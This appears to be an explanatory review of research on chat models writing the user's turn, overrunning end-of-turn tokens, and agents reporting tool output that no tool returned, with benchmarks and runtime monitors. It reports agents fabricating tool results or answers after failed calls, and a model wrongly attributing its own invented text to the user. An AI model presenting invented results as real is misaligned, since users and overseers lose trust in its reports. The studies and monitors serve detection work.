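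Adding a question to the user at the end of the answer, such as "What do you think?", changed the wording of 99 percent of gpt-oss-120b's user turns on IFBench and raised its follow-up rate from 1.3 to 25.7 percent. It changed just as many of GLM-4.7's turns, but produced almost no gain in follow-ups. Only 6.3 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's turns changed, so at temperature 0, what that model writes as the user barely depends on what it has just written as the assistant.

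Some of the rates for undamaged answers differ between the paper's tables. For gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, one table gives 1.0 percent and another gives 20.7 percent. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the jump to 55 percent, but it makes the smaller changes somewhat less certain.

Training can also change the follow-up rate. Shekkizhar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples of multi-turn collaboration on maths problems, with loss only on the assistant's turns. Its follow-up rate at temperature 0 rose from 1 to 48 percent on IFBench and from 2 to 46 percent on GPQA Diamond. So a model can get much better at writing the user's turn without being trained on it directly, a result that can't be inferred from the loss formula alone. However, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9 to 40.3 percent. A version trained by reinforcement learning kept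 its accuracy (67.4 percent), but its follow-up rate on IFBench rose only to 10 percent. It is unknown whether larger models would respond the same way.

### What a low follow-up rate might mean

A model with a low rate may still be able to predict a user's reaction. If its training conversations mostly had one request and one answer, a user tag would nearly always have introduced a new request, and the model would have learned to expect one. Shekkizhar and colleagues can't see the chat-training data of any model they tested, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of explanation.

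The researchers have some evidence that it isn't the whole explanation. Qwen models of different sizes share a template but have different follow-up rates. When the researchers used real conversations, many of them about health, with the user's last message removed, the rates were between 19 and 48 percent.

Only 1.4 percent of the Qwen turns were labeled as new requests, although a model that had learned to expect a new request should write one. Qwen usually repeated the old request instead. Perhaps the model is copying whatever came after the previous user tag, which would be an easy pattern to pick up from the preceding text.

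The benchmarks also lack a human baseline. A real user who gets a correct answer to a multiple-choice chemistry question may well have nothing to add, and would often just leave. It isn't obvious how often a model should write a follow-up in the user's turn, but it surely shouldn't copy the question word for word every time.

### Models trained to play the user

Developers often want a simulated user to test an assistant, and they usually instruct a chat model to act as one. This is easier for the model than writing after a bare user tag, because it has been told what role to play. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compares such instructed models with UserLM, a model trained on the users' side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. UserLM writes the user's messages from a one-line description of what the user wants.

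Naous and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. On real user messages, with the user's goal supplied, UserLM-8b scored 4.3, Llama-3-8B-Instruct 21.4 and its base model 48.1. The chat model predicted real users better than the base model did, so assistant training evidently hadn't erased that ability, though some of the gap may only reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the chat template. When they trained models to play users, starting from a base model worked better than starting from a chat model, which suggests that assistant training does make the user's role harder to learn.

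A detector of AI-generated text gave real users' messages an average 90 percent likelihood of being human. UserLM-8b's messages got 80 percent, and no instructed chat model's messages got more than about 3 percent.

Naous and colleagues also tested whether a model playing the user would answer its own question. The user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who wanted to know the answer wouldn't supply it. GPT-4o tried to answer in about 61 percent of cases, the smaller GPT-4o mini in about 20 percent, and UserLM-8b in 6 percent. GPT-4o is a stronger assistant than GPT-4o mini, but it was worse at playing the user on this test. Among the Qwen3.5 models, a stronger assistant was sometimes better at writing the user's turn and sometimes worse.

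An assistant's test score depends partly on which model plays the user. GPT-4o scored 74.6 percent on a set of maths and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. That's plausible, but UserLM-8b also passed on less of the information in the task, so GPT-4o may have failed some tasks because it didn't have the information it needed.

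In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in Qwen3.5-9B's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and averaged its activations for each. They then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents the user's role. When they shifted the activations in that direction, the model's requests became shorter and more casual, and scored 3.8 out of 5 for user-likeness, up from 1.5.

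Most of the 20 assistant traits that Jeong and colleagues checked, such as "cooperative" and "accommodating", pointed away from the user direction, although the similarities were modest. In simulated conversations, the model's activation along the user direction weakened over successive turns. *SPASM* (2026) hypothesizes that a simulated user might drift back toward the assistant role like this because each assistant-like message stays in the conversation and makes another more likely.

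A stronger setting doesn't fully solve the problem. In a maths-tutoring simulation, the model playing the student expressed doubt in 57 percent of its messages at the strongest setting, compared with 34 percent for real students. That setting also reduced the differences between individual users that the prompt had specified.

### User-like text from Claude Opus 5

Outsiders can't choose where the role tags go in a closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic can easily run these experiments on Claude. The only evidence for Claude is anecdotal. In July 2026, people noticed that Claude Opus 5 sometimes replied with text that read like a user's message.

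*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post, reports that Claude writes very informal requests, transcripts of text messages and, occasionally, worries about eating disorders. Some of the samples in the comments are entire dialogues, including one of 28 turns in which Claude writes both a user who is unsure about a therapist's advice and the assistant who responds. Austin's Nerdy Things, in *claude opus 5 dangling document effect* (2026), separately reports essays, protocol specifications, fake interview transcripts and a short story of 10,601 characters.

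The forum post's author first thought the text had leaked from other people's prompts, and *What Claude saw below*, a newsletter article, mentions Reddit commenters who thought the same. The forum author later dropped that theory and suggested that Claude was filling in a user's message as a base model would. The style fits invention better than a leak, since the supposed users' messages, like Claude's own writing, favoured em dashes and words like "genuinely". When the forum author asked where the text had come from, Claude consistently and wrongly attributed it to the user.

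Commenters who tried to reproduce the behaviour had mixed results. One saw it in about 70 percent of tries. Another failed more than 30 times on Claude's website and then succeeded through the API. Enough people reproduced it that the behaviour is probably real, but nobody in the thread measured how common it is in ordinary use.

They also disagreed about what the text resembled. One commenter thought it felt much more human than Claude's usual writing. Others noticed how many samples dealt with mental illness, flattery or attempts to get around Claude's rules, and suspected that the text came from safety training. The author replied that people are more likely to post those samples than a cooking recipe. The OLMo 2 results make training data a reasonable guess for the source of the text, but checking this would require access to Anthropic's data.

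## Why does a model sometimes carry on past the end of its own turn?

A model carries on past its turn when it doesn't write the end-of-turn token, or when it writes the token but the software doesn't stop generating. Either way, the user sees extra text after the reply, sometimes written as if by the user. In many bug reports since 2024, the model had ended its turn correctly, but the software was set to stop at a different token.

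### How the software decides to stop

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, checks after every new token whether to stop. According to *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide from a separate software project called Forgather, the library compares the newest token's number with a list of end tokens and stops generating if it exactly matches one of them. If there is no list, the model keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

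The list of end tokens normally comes from a settings file called generation_config.json, which developers distribute with the model. Two older files also specify an end token, and the three files may not match. Transformers reads the older settings only if the newer file is missing, so a developer can correct an older file and see no change.

### One miss in a thousand

As an illustration, suppose the list is right and the model gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 99.9 percent at each of 1,000 turn endings. If the software samples from the whole vocabulary in proportion to the probabilities, the chance of at least one overrun is

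1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. An overrun needn't turn into a user's message, since the model may just add a sentence and then end its turn.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) never overruns in this example, and neither does top-p sampling at common settings. Top-p sampling adds tokens to a pool, most probable first, until their total probability reaches p, then samples only from that pool. With p = 0.9, the pool contains only the end-of-turn token.

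A temperature of 0.6 also makes probable tokens more probable. It raises a probability of 99.9 percent to at least 99.999 percent, which would cut the 63 percent to about 1 percent even without top-p. Meta's Llama 3 came with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, according to a settings file posted in a bug report by aliozts (2024), *Llama 3 8B Instruct Inference*. With those defaults, bad luck in sampling probably doesn't explain why a model overruns constantly.

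These safeguards are weaker if 99.9 percent is only an average. Suppose the model gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 100 percent at 998 endings and 50 percent at the other two. Unrestricted sampling then has a 75 percent chance of overrunning at least once. Top-p sampling at 0.9 no longer prevents this, because the pool also includes other tokens at those two endings. Greedy decoding can do even worse than sampling, because if another token is slightly more probable than the end-of-turn token, it picks that token on every run.

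### End tokens lost in training

In fine-tuning, a model learns to end its turn from a single term in the loss for each reply, the one for the end token, so a small mistake in the training code can remove this training completely. The simplest mistake is to leave the end token out of the data. In one set of fine-tuning code for LLaMA, the end token was an empty string, so the examples had no end marker, and the resulting model always wrote until it reached the length limit.

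Padding can cause a subtler fault. Training software usually processes examples in batches of equal length, so it fills out the shorter ones with a padding token and excludes that token from the loss. Some models have no padding token, so developers often reuse the end token. If the code then excludes every copy of that token from the loss, it also excludes the one that marks the real end of each reply.

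A developer fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on data that contained end tokens, and the loss fell steadily, but the model always wrote to the maximum length. The developer described the problem in a forum thread, *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, and eventually traced it to the Hugging Face code that assembles batches, which masked the padding token.

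The falling loss didn't reveal the problem because it doesn't include the masked token. In the earlier example, "2 + 2 = 4.", masking the end-of-turn token would lower the reply's loss from about 1.54 to 0.84, making training appear to go better.

A separate padding token solves the problem, as does masking by position instead of token number. According to a forum answer, *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels* (2026), the batching code still ignores padding by default, so developers who reuse the end token should check the mask.

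*Mask Your User Tokens* (Gottesman, 2024) shows a correct loss mask token by token. The end-of-turn token after each reply counts toward the training loss, but the separate end-of-conversation token does not. A model trained this way learns to finish a reply with the end-of-turn token but isn't trained to write the end-of-conversation token, so software that stops generating only at that second token may never stop.

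### Software that stops at the wrong token

In April 2024, Llama 3 could carry on past the end of its turn. The model has one token for the end of a text (128001) and another for the end of a turn (128009). Its chat template used 128009, and the chat model had learned to write it, but Meta's settings listed only 128001 as a stop token.

aliozts ran the 8-billion-parameter chat model on vLLM, a program for serving models, and found that it went on generating after its answer if the request had no length limit. Adding 128009 as a stop token in the request fixed this. Correcting generation_config.json didn't, because vLLM wasn't reading that file. The maintainers changed this in version 0.4.1.

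Users reported different kinds of overrun. One commenter on *Update generation_config.json*, a proposed correction to Meta's settings, wrote that the model "will generate new text for the user". In another discussion, *Not stopping after first generation*, the model kept starting new assistant messages and repeatedly said goodbye to itself. A model with no direct training on who speaks next could plausibly do either, but we can't tell from the discussions which tokens Meta masked.

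The sample code in Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* offered an early workaround by passing both end tokens manually, but people who used other programs had to find this out for themselves. Meta later corrected its settings. *llama : support Llama 3 HF conversion*, by Mangrulkar and Gerganov, added a check that recognises several end tokens to llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers.

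The correction didn't work for everyone. One person who applied it got endless empty assistant messages instead of user text. Another also had to turn off an option that removes special tokens from the output and add the end-of-turn token as a custom stop string. Presumably the program had been deleting the token before checking for it.

The same kind of mismatch has come up with newer models. With Gemma 3, vLLM checked for token 1, but the model wrote its end-of-turn token, 106, and repeated it until it reached the length limit. In *fix(gguf): Use EOS token ID from GGUF metadata instead of HF tokenizer*, kitaekatt proposed taking the number from the model file, and in March 2026 moved the fix into a larger set of changes. A model that runs past its end token may start a new message or, as Gemma 3 did here, repeat the token.

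The software also has to stop generating text after a tool call. aldehir (2026) reports in *common : add gemma 4 specialized parser* that Gemma 4 kept writing after its tool calls in llama.cpp. The fix treats the token that opens a tool's response as an end token, as the model's own settings already did. dkundel-openai and Cuenca similarly added the call marker to the list of end tokens in the settings of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

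After that change, users complained that gpt-oss-120b could no longer request two tool calls in one turn, because the software now stopped after the first. Some removed the marker from the list, which restored the second call, but they also reported hallucinated output and runs that filled the model's context window.

Software can also stop generation too early for other reasons. *Detect MTP truncation at reasoning-to-tool-call boundary* (ToastyTheBot, 2026) describes a vLLM fault that affects speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by proposing several tokens at once and then checking them. An end token could appear among those tokens as the model moved from its reasoning to a tool call, and vLLM would stop there and discard the rest. The proposed fix was still a draft in May 2026.

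The GLM models are unusual in using the user tag as their end-of-turn token. *Thinking tokens issue*, a discussion of GLM-4.5, includes llama.cpp code that assigns the tag this function, and a server log in *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?* shows a GLM-4.7 reply stopping at the same token. These models therefore open the user's turn every time they finish a reply, and if the software misses the tag, the model can go straight on to write the user's message. The earlier point that training on assistant text gives a model no practice at writing the user tag doesn't apply to GLM if its training counts the token that ends a reply.

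### A template the model didn't learn

The model may also fail to write the right end token because the prompt looks different from its training data. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that giving gpt-oss models the wrong format can cause "cascading generation issues". One likely reason is that a badly formatted reply becomes part of the next prompt.

astcan found a clear example in a modified version of GLM-4.6 and described it in *eos/eom token issue, or possibly chat template?*. With llama.cpp's option for using the model's own template switched off, an end marker appeared on the screen after the reply, but generation stopped. With the option on, the model wrote a user message and another assistant reply before astcan stopped it by hand. The person who had prepared the file discovered that it contained no template, because copying the files had left it out, and added one.

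GLM ends its replies with a user tag, but the marker that appeared on the screen was different. llama.cpp had probably fallen back on a generic format, and the model had followed it.

Leaving out a single token can change a model's predictions substantially. In the discussion of aldehir's change, a user called sashoism measured Gemma 4's predictions with and without the token that marks the beginning of a text. With it, the 26-billion-parameter model assigned a probability of 99.999 percent to the token that closes its reasoning. Without it, that probability fell to 62 percent, and most of the rest went to the word "The". The test used only one prompt, and closing the reasoning isn't the same as ending the turn. But if the probability of an end-of-turn token fell that far, top-p sampling at 0.9 would no longer prevent the model from continuing past its turn.

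Adding too many special tokens is also a mistake. Hugging Face warns that a developer who formats a conversation as text and then converts it to tokens separately can end up with duplicate special tokens, which hurt performance. It recommends doing both in one step.

Developers can create a related mismatch when they add a chat template to a base model. The base model learned one end token in pretraining, and the template adds another for the end of a turn. According to Forgather, the software should stop at either token, but a common bug is a settings file that still lists only the original. If the template never puts the new token at the end of a turn, changing the list won't help, because the model has no examples of the token to learn from.

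### Speakers marked by ordinary words

This is harder to prevent when a template marks speakers with plain words such as "Human:". After a complete answer, another "Human:" may be the most likely continuation of the document, and a base model hasn't been trained to avoid writing it.

The software doesn't interpret the words either. A developer can set "Human:" as a stop sequence, which is a useful safeguard, but the software will then also cut off a reply when a user has asked for a dialogue between a human and a robot.

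Special tokens avoid this conflict but don't entirely remove the problem. A model can still type "Human:" in ordinary characters within its own message, as some coding agents do, then invent a request and perhaps answer it before writing the end-of-turn token. The software correctly stops at that token, so changing the list of end tokens would not have prevented the invented request.

### Gemini 2.0 Pro and the next user prompt

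In 2025, users of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental reported that it sometimes wrote their next prompt for them. The thread *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt* on Google's developer forum opens with a test in which a user asked questions about a document without supplying it. Gemini answered the questions, then wrote a new turn in which the user promised to provide the text, followed by the text itself.

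The same user later posted two Spanish grammar exercises that ended with praise such as "Excellent! All forms and infinitives are correct". The praise could be the user's next message or Gemini assessing its own work, so the missing document is better evidence.

The user speculated that Google had trained the model on too many long conversations about retrieving information from context. Another user called the behaviour hallucination and wondered whether Google was in the middle of an update. That user regenerated the reply with a lower token limit, which seemed to help, and told Gemini not to simulate the user's prompts, which helped somewhat. A lower limit can cut off an invented prompt but doesn't make the model better at ending its turn.

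The fault was intermittent. A wrong end token in Google's settings is therefore a less likely cause, because it should affect nearly every reply. A low probability for the end-of-turn token in certain contexts would fit better. But the first user reached Gemini through a separate interface, Open WebUI, and nobody in the thread posted the raw tokens, so the cause remains unknown.

### GPT-4o in the user's voice

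A similar fault occurred in speech. In August 2024, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety report for a model that could listen and talk, reported that the model had sometimes imitated the user's voice. TechRadar's *It's not an echo* quotes OpenAI as saying that this happened unintentionally in "rare instances" during testing. The Decoder describes one example in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued the sentence in a voice resembling the user's.

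OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices made with professional actors. It also added a classifier, a separate program that checks the generated audio and ends the conversation if the voice differs from the approved one. OpenAI acknowledged that the weakness remained but said the classifier made the remaining risk minimal.

GPT-4o may have been taking the user's turn, or it may have been continuing its own sentence in the wrong voice. OpenAI treats the incident as unauthorised voice generation. An end-of-turn token offers little protection if the voice changes before the turn ends, which is a good reason to check the audio itself.

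### Finding the fault

The best place to start is the raw output with special tokens visible, because many programs hide them. The next step is to find out which end tokens the software recognises. Transformers can print its list, and llama.cpp logs its own when it loads a model, as shown in *Weird result with gemma-4-E4B-i1-GGUF:Q4_K_M with llama.cpp*.

| Observation | Likely fault | What to try |
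|---|---|---|
| The correct end-of-turn token appears, followed by a new message or more copies of the token | The software isn't stopping at that token | Add it to the list the program actually reads, and check that the request doesn't override it |
| The model overruns only after tool calls | The list lacks the token that hands control to the tool | Add that token, then test whether the model can still make several calls in one turn |
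| A fine-tuned model never writes an end token | The token was missing from the training data or masked as padding | Check the last token of a reply and its place in the loss mask, then train again |
| Markers from another model family appear, or the model overruns only in one program | The template is missing or wrong | Compare the exact prompt tokens with the model's documented format |
| The same prompt sometimes overruns and sometimes doesn't | The end-of-turn token has too little probability at that point | Look at its probability there, then try a lower temperature or top-p |
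| "Human:" and an invented request come before the end-of-turn token | The model wrote another speaker's words inside its own message | Consider a stop sequence, since changing the end-token list won't help |

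## Why do models report tool output that no tool returned?

Models can make up convincing tool output because they learned what programs usually print during pretraining. They may present it as real because the conversation's format lets them write a result before any tool has run, because a tool has failed and left a gap in the answer, or because training rewarded answers that look complete. Experiments support the explanations based on format and failed tools, but the evidence about training is indirect.

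### A terminal with no computer behind it

In December 2022, Jonas Degrave asked ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal and reply only with what the terminal would show. ChatGPT listed the contents of a home folder, appeared to create a file and later displayed its text, and printed the first ten prime numbers when Degrave gave it a short program. It wrote all of this output without running any commands on a computer. By the end, Degrave had got ChatGPT to invent replies from imagined versions of its own programming interface. Willison (2022), who linked to the experiment on his blog, found the results surprisingly realistic.

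Degrave had asked for an imitation, so this wasn't an error. ChatGPT could copy the text of the new file from earlier in the conversation and work out the primes from the program. But the contents of the home folder weren't in the conversation and didn't follow from anything in it, so ChatGPT had to invent them.

### Output a model can work out

CruxEval is a common test of how well models predict program output. It contains 800 Python functions, each between 3 and 13 lines long. Given a function and an input, the model has to write the exact output without running the code. In the table, the Llama scores come from *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) and the others from *CWM*, Meta's report on Code World Model.

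| Model | How it answers | Correct outputs (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Directly | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict output | Directly | 49.3 |
| Code World Model | Directly | 66.6 |
| Code World Model | After listing the variables line by line | 87.7 |
| Code World Model | After reasoning in words | 94.3 |

Code World Model does much better when it writes out intermediate steps first. Its lists of variables took about 500 tokens on average, and its reasoning in words took nearly 1,200. The model scored 85.0 percent in a later test, reported in *Debugging code world models* (2026).

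Training on records of running programs can make a model much better at predicting output without making it a better agent. Meta trained several smaller models, with 8 billion parameters each, on different mixtures of data. Adding such records raised the CruxEval score from 44.6 to 73.9 percent, but the share of real software bugs the model could fix stayed at about 18 percent.

A small error rate per step adds up over a long program. On CruxEval, Code World Model predicted 96.9 percent of individual program states exactly. If its errors were independent, it would get every state right in a 20-step program about 53 percent of the time (0.969²⁰). This is a rough estimate, because real errors probably cluster in harder programs.

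*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how models without tools handle longer runs. Its 400 cases came from 371 programs, mostly contest solutions, and each had one input that needed a shorter run and one that needed a longer run. In one case, the input for the longer run made the program go through a loop 1,002 times, and the model had to arrive at exactly 251502.

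GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right output in 93.0 percent of the shorter runs with a high reasoning setting and 46.2 percent with its minimal one. For the longer runs, the scores were 77.0 and 32.9 percent. For the values of variables partway through a loop, they were 65.5 and 7.8 percent. Of the seven model settings, the best solved 6 of 120 tasks based on one library routine for network problems, and the others solved none.

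Chen and colleagues caution that longer inputs also changed other things, such as the path through the code and the size of the numbers, so length alone may not explain the drop. They also kept only one answer per question, but the effect of reasoning is too large to be due to chance. A model that invents a terminal's output in the middle of a reply probably doesn't simulate the program carefully first, so the scores at the minimal setting may better indicate how accurate such output is.

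### Files the model has never seen

Reasoning can help a model predict a Python function's output, because the output follows from the code and the input, and the model can read both. It doesn't help in the same way with `ls`, because that output depends on what is on a particular disk.

The model calculates the probability of each possible listing from its input alone, so the probabilities are the same whatever the disk holds. Suppose 1,000 people, each with their own folder, send the model exactly the same text. If the most common listing occurs in three of those folders, even the best model will guess right at most 0.3 percent of the time on average. That limit rises only if the input contains a clue, such as an earlier mention of report.pdf.

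Developers who want an accurate imitation therefore have to supply information from the real machine. In *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* (2026), the prompt for GPT-4o mini describes a Linux computer, including the owner, permissions, size and timestamp of items in its file system. The paper compares GPT-4o mini with models trained on recorded commands and output from the same environment.

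The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on models trained to simulate terminals, search engines and other environments, accounts for this limit in its scoring. If a command's output follows from the earlier conversation, the simulated output has to match the real output exactly. For files and software that were already on the machine, it only has to look plausible, because a simulator can't know which exact version of a program a particular computer has. The same rule applies to process numbers and timestamps.

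Even so, the best score for simulating a terminal was 59.2 out of 100, from Claude Opus 4.8. The Qwen Team's larger simulator scored 57.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 53.7. These numbers are a judge model's ratings on five qualities, so they don't mean that 59 percent of the output was correct. All three judge models the team tried rated format and consistency highest and factual accuracy lowest. This makes an invented result harder to spot, since the output looks more convincing than it is accurate.

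### An action and its result in one completion

Many agents use a text format called ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes a "Thought" about what to do next and then an "Action", a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result under the label "Observation" and calls the model again. These steps repeat until the model writes a "Final Answer".

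The labels are ordinary words, so the model can write "Observation" as easily as "Thought". If nothing stops the model after its action, it could write the observation itself, as the table shows for the folder example. All five lines come from a single completion, the text a model generates in one call.

| Line in the completion | Who should have written it |
|---|---|
| Thought: I need to list the folder. | Model |
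| Action: list the files in this folder | Model |
| Observation: notes.txt, budget.xlsx | Harness, after running the tool |
| Thought: I have the file names now. | Model, after reading the result |
| Final Answer: The folder contains notes.txt and budget.xlsx. | Model, after reading the result |

The folder does contain notes.txt and report.pdf, but no tool has listed its contents. If the harness accepts the last line as the answer, the user gets a listing the model made up.

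A stop sequence of "Observation:" would end generation before the invented listing. But a model can also skip that line and go straight from the action to the final answer. The stop sequence then never appears, so the harness has to stop generation right after the action or reject an answer that arrives before the tool has run.

### Thirteen agents in a harness without a stop sequence

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models in a ReAct harness with no stop sequence. If a completion contained both an action and a final answer, the harness took the answer and ignored the action. The tasks, such as looking up the temperature in London or scheduling an appointment, involved simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping.

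Gurram counted a trace (the record of one run) as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but its answer still reported a tool's result or claimed to have taken an action. The count excludes refusals, placeholders and statements of what the agent intended to do. All figures in the table are percentages of traces. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini were each tested on 50 tasks, and every other model on 200.

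| Model | Traces with a tool call | Fabricated, according to a fixed rule | Fabricated, according to an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 42.5 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0 | 38.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.0 | 17.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
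| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.0 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| o3-mini | 88.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the rule flagged a trace, the judge nearly always agreed, but the rule missed about a third of the traces the judge flagged. Gurram therefore treats the rule's figures as lower bounds. The judge's figures are provisional because people haven't yet labelled these traces for fabrication.

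These runs were also part of another experiment, in which Gurram changed one detail of the agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester. This shouldn't have affected the fabrication rates, because the change required a tool call and the fabricated traces had none.

The nine proprietary models produced 469 traces without a tool call. All but seven of these had a completion that contained both an action and a final answer. So the model had usually written a tool request, but the harness discarded it because an answer followed.

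Models that skipped more calls generally fabricated more results. The harness made fabrication possible, but it didn't determine how often a model fabricated a result when no tool had run. According to the judge, GPT-4.1 mini did so in 28 of its 30 traces without a call, while GPT-4o mini did so in only 29 of 120.

Gurram also ran Qwen2.5-14B with native function calling, where the model requests tools in a dedicated format instead of under a plain-text label. The model called tools in 93.5 percent of traces, compared with 61 percent in the ReAct harness. This is good evidence that the interface matters, although it compares how often the model called tools, not how often it fabricated answers.

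Models also fabricated results when the tools were real. To test whether simulated tools were the cause, Gurram had four OpenAI models do 80 other tasks with simulated tools and again with real ones, including a search engine and a Python interpreter. The models fabricated results in 13.8 percent of the simulated runs and 11.6 percent of the real ones. The difference was larger for GPT-4.1 (23.8 and 15.0 percent).

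The harness also didn't show the models what parameters each tool accepted. When Gurram supplied this information in a later run, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 28.2 to 54.5 percent. A better harness might also have changed the fabrication rates, which Gurram describes as properties of models "in this harness, not of models in general."

The study is also limited because one independent researcher did it, most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and each model ran only once on each of these tasks. Gurram withdrew several claims from earlier versions of the paper after finding problems in how they had scored the results. The explanation for the missing tool calls seems more reliable than the rates, because it follows from the harness's rules and text in the logs. The harness would ignore the action of any model that writes an action and an answer together, but it is unknown how often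 current models would do this.

### A monitor that has nothing to check

Gurram also tested a monitor, a small program that stops the agent after a second tool error and blocks answers containing a number that appears in no tool result. It takes about 7 microseconds per trace and doesn't call a language model.

With GPT-4o mini, the monitor reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8 to 32.8 percent by withholding a third of all answers. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced it to 37.1 percent. Under a more reliable way of scoring, the monitor did worse than choosing tasks at random. It withheld an answer on 186 tasks, and GPT-4o mini got 100 of them wrong when it ran without the monitor. A random choice of 186 tasks should have included about 130 that it got wrong.

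The rule about numbers did especially badly. Only 24 percent of the cases it blocked were ones the agent got wrong without the monitor, partly because the rule mistook list numbering and parts of dates for invented figures.

The monitor also couldn't catch fabrication when the agent made no tool call, because there was no tool output to compare the answer with. This seems fixable, since Gurram's method for counting fabrication starts by checking whether the agent received any output, and a harness has that information while the agent is running.

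### When a tool fails

In Gurram's fabricated traces, the tool never ran. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents do when a tool runs but fails. They gave agents a real file system, databases, a local web server and a restricted terminal, then made selected tool calls time out, hit a locked file or return only part of the data. Each of the 30 tasks could still be solved correctly another way.

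Four models completed 525 runs each with a planned fault, 2,100 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers with the correct ones.

| Model | Fabricated (percent) | Honest failure (percent) | Correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |

A run counts as an honest failure if the agent reports that the data is unavailable or gives no result. "Fabrication" is broader here than in the rest of this discussion because it includes wrong answers based on real but incomplete data. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent didn't invent the missing rows, but it reported the sum of the rows it had, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750.

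Agents fabricated answers most often when a tool returned a cut-off result that looked normal, doing so in 38.3 percent of runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, they fabricated an answer in 15.3 percent of runs and failed honestly in 78.1 percent.

A follow-up experiment varied what the tool returned while keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Models fabricated data in 35.2 percent of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8 percent when it returned an empty result, and 16.0 percent when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. The gap between the partial-data and unavailable-data conditions varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25 percent of runs in the first condition and none in the second, while Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 37 and 33 percent.

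The figures for refused access are more relevant to fabricated tool output in the strict sense, because the failed call gave the agent no data. Even the 15.3 percent may include some ordinary mistakes, since an agent could have found the wrong data elsewhere and used it. The headline range of 6 to 26 percent is less useful because it mixes invented values with misread ones.

Kaynar and colleagues argue that agents fabricate because they accept bad data without noticing, which they call silent ingestion. The results don't fit very well with the alternative explanation, that agents make something up after repeated retries fail. When faults persisted, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that repeated it once or not at all. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, the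 agent repeated the call at most once.

The agents chose when to retry, so the comparison of retries isn't an experiment. An agent has a reason to try again after a visible error, but not after a cut-off table. The experiment that changed only the tool's response is therefore stronger evidence for silent ingestion.

Gurram's experiment with altered tool calls also supports this. In 277 pairs of runs, the agent solved the task with its original call, and the altered call ran without an error. The agent failed in 186 of those 277 altered runs. The tool had returned a real result for the wrong city or patient, and the agent seldom repeated the call with the right one.

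Reasoning sometimes helps agents notice bad data. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent across all models, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The agents had apparently used some of that reasoning to recognise when they couldn't answer.

### A monitor that sends answers back

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, but theirs lets the agent try again. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to watch the run once an error has appeared, and it can give the agent advice, such as to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor checks it in several ways:

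- Code looks for the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
- For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent received.
- In the remaining cases, a language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question.

The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. Without the language model's check for a changed question, fabrication fell only to 13.4 percent.

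An early version of the monitor used a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Comparing values with the tool output is more reliable because the monitor only has to check whether the agent could have got its value from a tool, which it can do without the right answer.

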